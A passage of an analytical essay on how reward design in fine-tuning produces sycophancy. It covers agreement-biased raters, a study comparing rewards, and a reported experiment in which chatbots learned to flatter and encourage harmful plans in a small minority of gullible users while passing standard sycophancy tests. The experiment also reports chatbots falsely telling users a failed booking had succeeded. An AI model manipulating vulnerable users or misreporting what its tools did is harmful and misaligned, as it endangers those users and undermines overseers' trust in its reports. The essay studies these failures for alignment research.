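A modest preference for agreement leaves a confident model almost as truthful as before, but a strong one makes even a model that agreed once in a hundred times agree nearly always. If every agreeing answer earns the same extra reward, the ratio grows exponentially with β, so stronger training on the same reward can move a model from the middle column to the last. This process only makes some answers more probable than others, without removing the model's information about mistaken people.

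Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia trace the preference for agreement to the people who compare the answers. In their experiments, reward models that favoured agreement were common, and they shifted the language model's behaviour in every configuration tested. Many raters here make the same mistake as the owner who gives full marks for the wrong jar of coffee. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before RLHF. Since sycophancy here means agreeing with a false belief, someone first has to know which beliefs are false, and they can't learn this from the user's approval.

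So pretraining supplies variety that the fine-tuning population may lack. Whether a model acts on that variety depends on what fine-tuning rewards, and a reward based on approval can favour ignoring it.

### Changing the reward and keeping the conversations

The OpenAI study compared two rewards on the same data. Jagadeesh and colleagues generated the conversations by asking for realistic situations with conflicting interests, adversarial framing or uncertain facts, so some of the simulated users were probably mistaken or manipulative. But the study did not vary the users' honesty or competence separately. The model's broad improvement on outside evaluations is therefore evidence for training on varied situations with a good reward, but provides little evidence about variety among principals.

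A grader scored each reply against criteria written for that conversation, so a reply could earn a high score without pleasing the user. In one evaluation example, a user said that she was stopping a sedative that week, would be home alone, didn't need a doctor and just wanted some calming films to watch. The model with standard training recommended films, while the one with beneficial-trait training first warned her that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urged her to get medical advice. Her message was sincere, but it was a poor guide to what she needed, and she might well have rated the film recommendations higher.

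To find out whether the conversations or the reward made the difference, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model trained with the original reward improved significantly on seven. Both models were exposed to the same varied and difficult situations, so exposure was not enough by itself to produce the improvement.

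The beneficial training was a small part of the mixture, which suggests that it drew on abilities the model already had. If so, fine-tuning can bring out knowledge from pretraining as well as suppress it. Later fine-tuning can undo some of the gain. When the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice, a model that had not gone through reinforcement learning lost 0.36 points on a general test of misalignment, while the beneficial-trait model lost 0.08. They caution that any long reinforcement learning run might have made the model harder to change, whatever it rewarded.

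### Learning which users are easy to please

An earlier experiment shows what can happen when a model does learn to tell its principals apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the ratings of simulated users. Most of the experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In one setting, users discussed a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning the chatbot could get a good rating from them by harmful means, here by encouraging the behaviour. The others rated sound advice more highly.

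When only 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans. It continued to give the other 98% appropriate advice. The descriptions of gameable users often implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions didn't say so.

The users varied in a feature that mattered, and the model inferred something about each user and adapted to it, which is much of what advocates of varied principals hope for. But a good rating counted as success with every user, so the model learned what each one would approve of. Most users approved of good advice. The gameable users were distinguishing principals, and their ratings rewarded the proxy goal of approval.

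In the earlier notation, α was 0.02, and q was 1 because the record of success repeated the user's mistake every time. If each user counts for one point, inferring what these users really needed had an expected advantage of α(1 − 2q) = −0.02. The advantage would have stayed negative with more users of the same two kinds.

Here 2% was enough, whereas ordinary training often failed to correct the cheese-seeking mice at 1%. One likely reason is that a language model can already recognize a gullible person from a short description, so it had less to learn than a mouse network trained from scratch. The method also trained on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, which may have given rare users more influence. If the first explanation is right, the knowledge of human weakness that the pretraining rejoinder relies on made the exploitation easier.

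All the users and ratings were simulated, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, not how often it happens with real people. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of people who give such ratings would be enough to produce the same behaviour. They say real ratings go wrong because people like to hear that they are right, rate before the consequences appear, and can't see everything the chatbot does, and because a few may deliberately reward harmful behaviour.

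Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity would have missed the problem. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently on them from the original model, probably because the tests contained none of the cues it had learned to respond to. Mixing in conventional safety data didn't reliably help, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data.

Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, with mixed results. In a booking task, the chatbot's tool failed but the user couldn't see the error. Training on ratings had taught the chatbot to say that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead.
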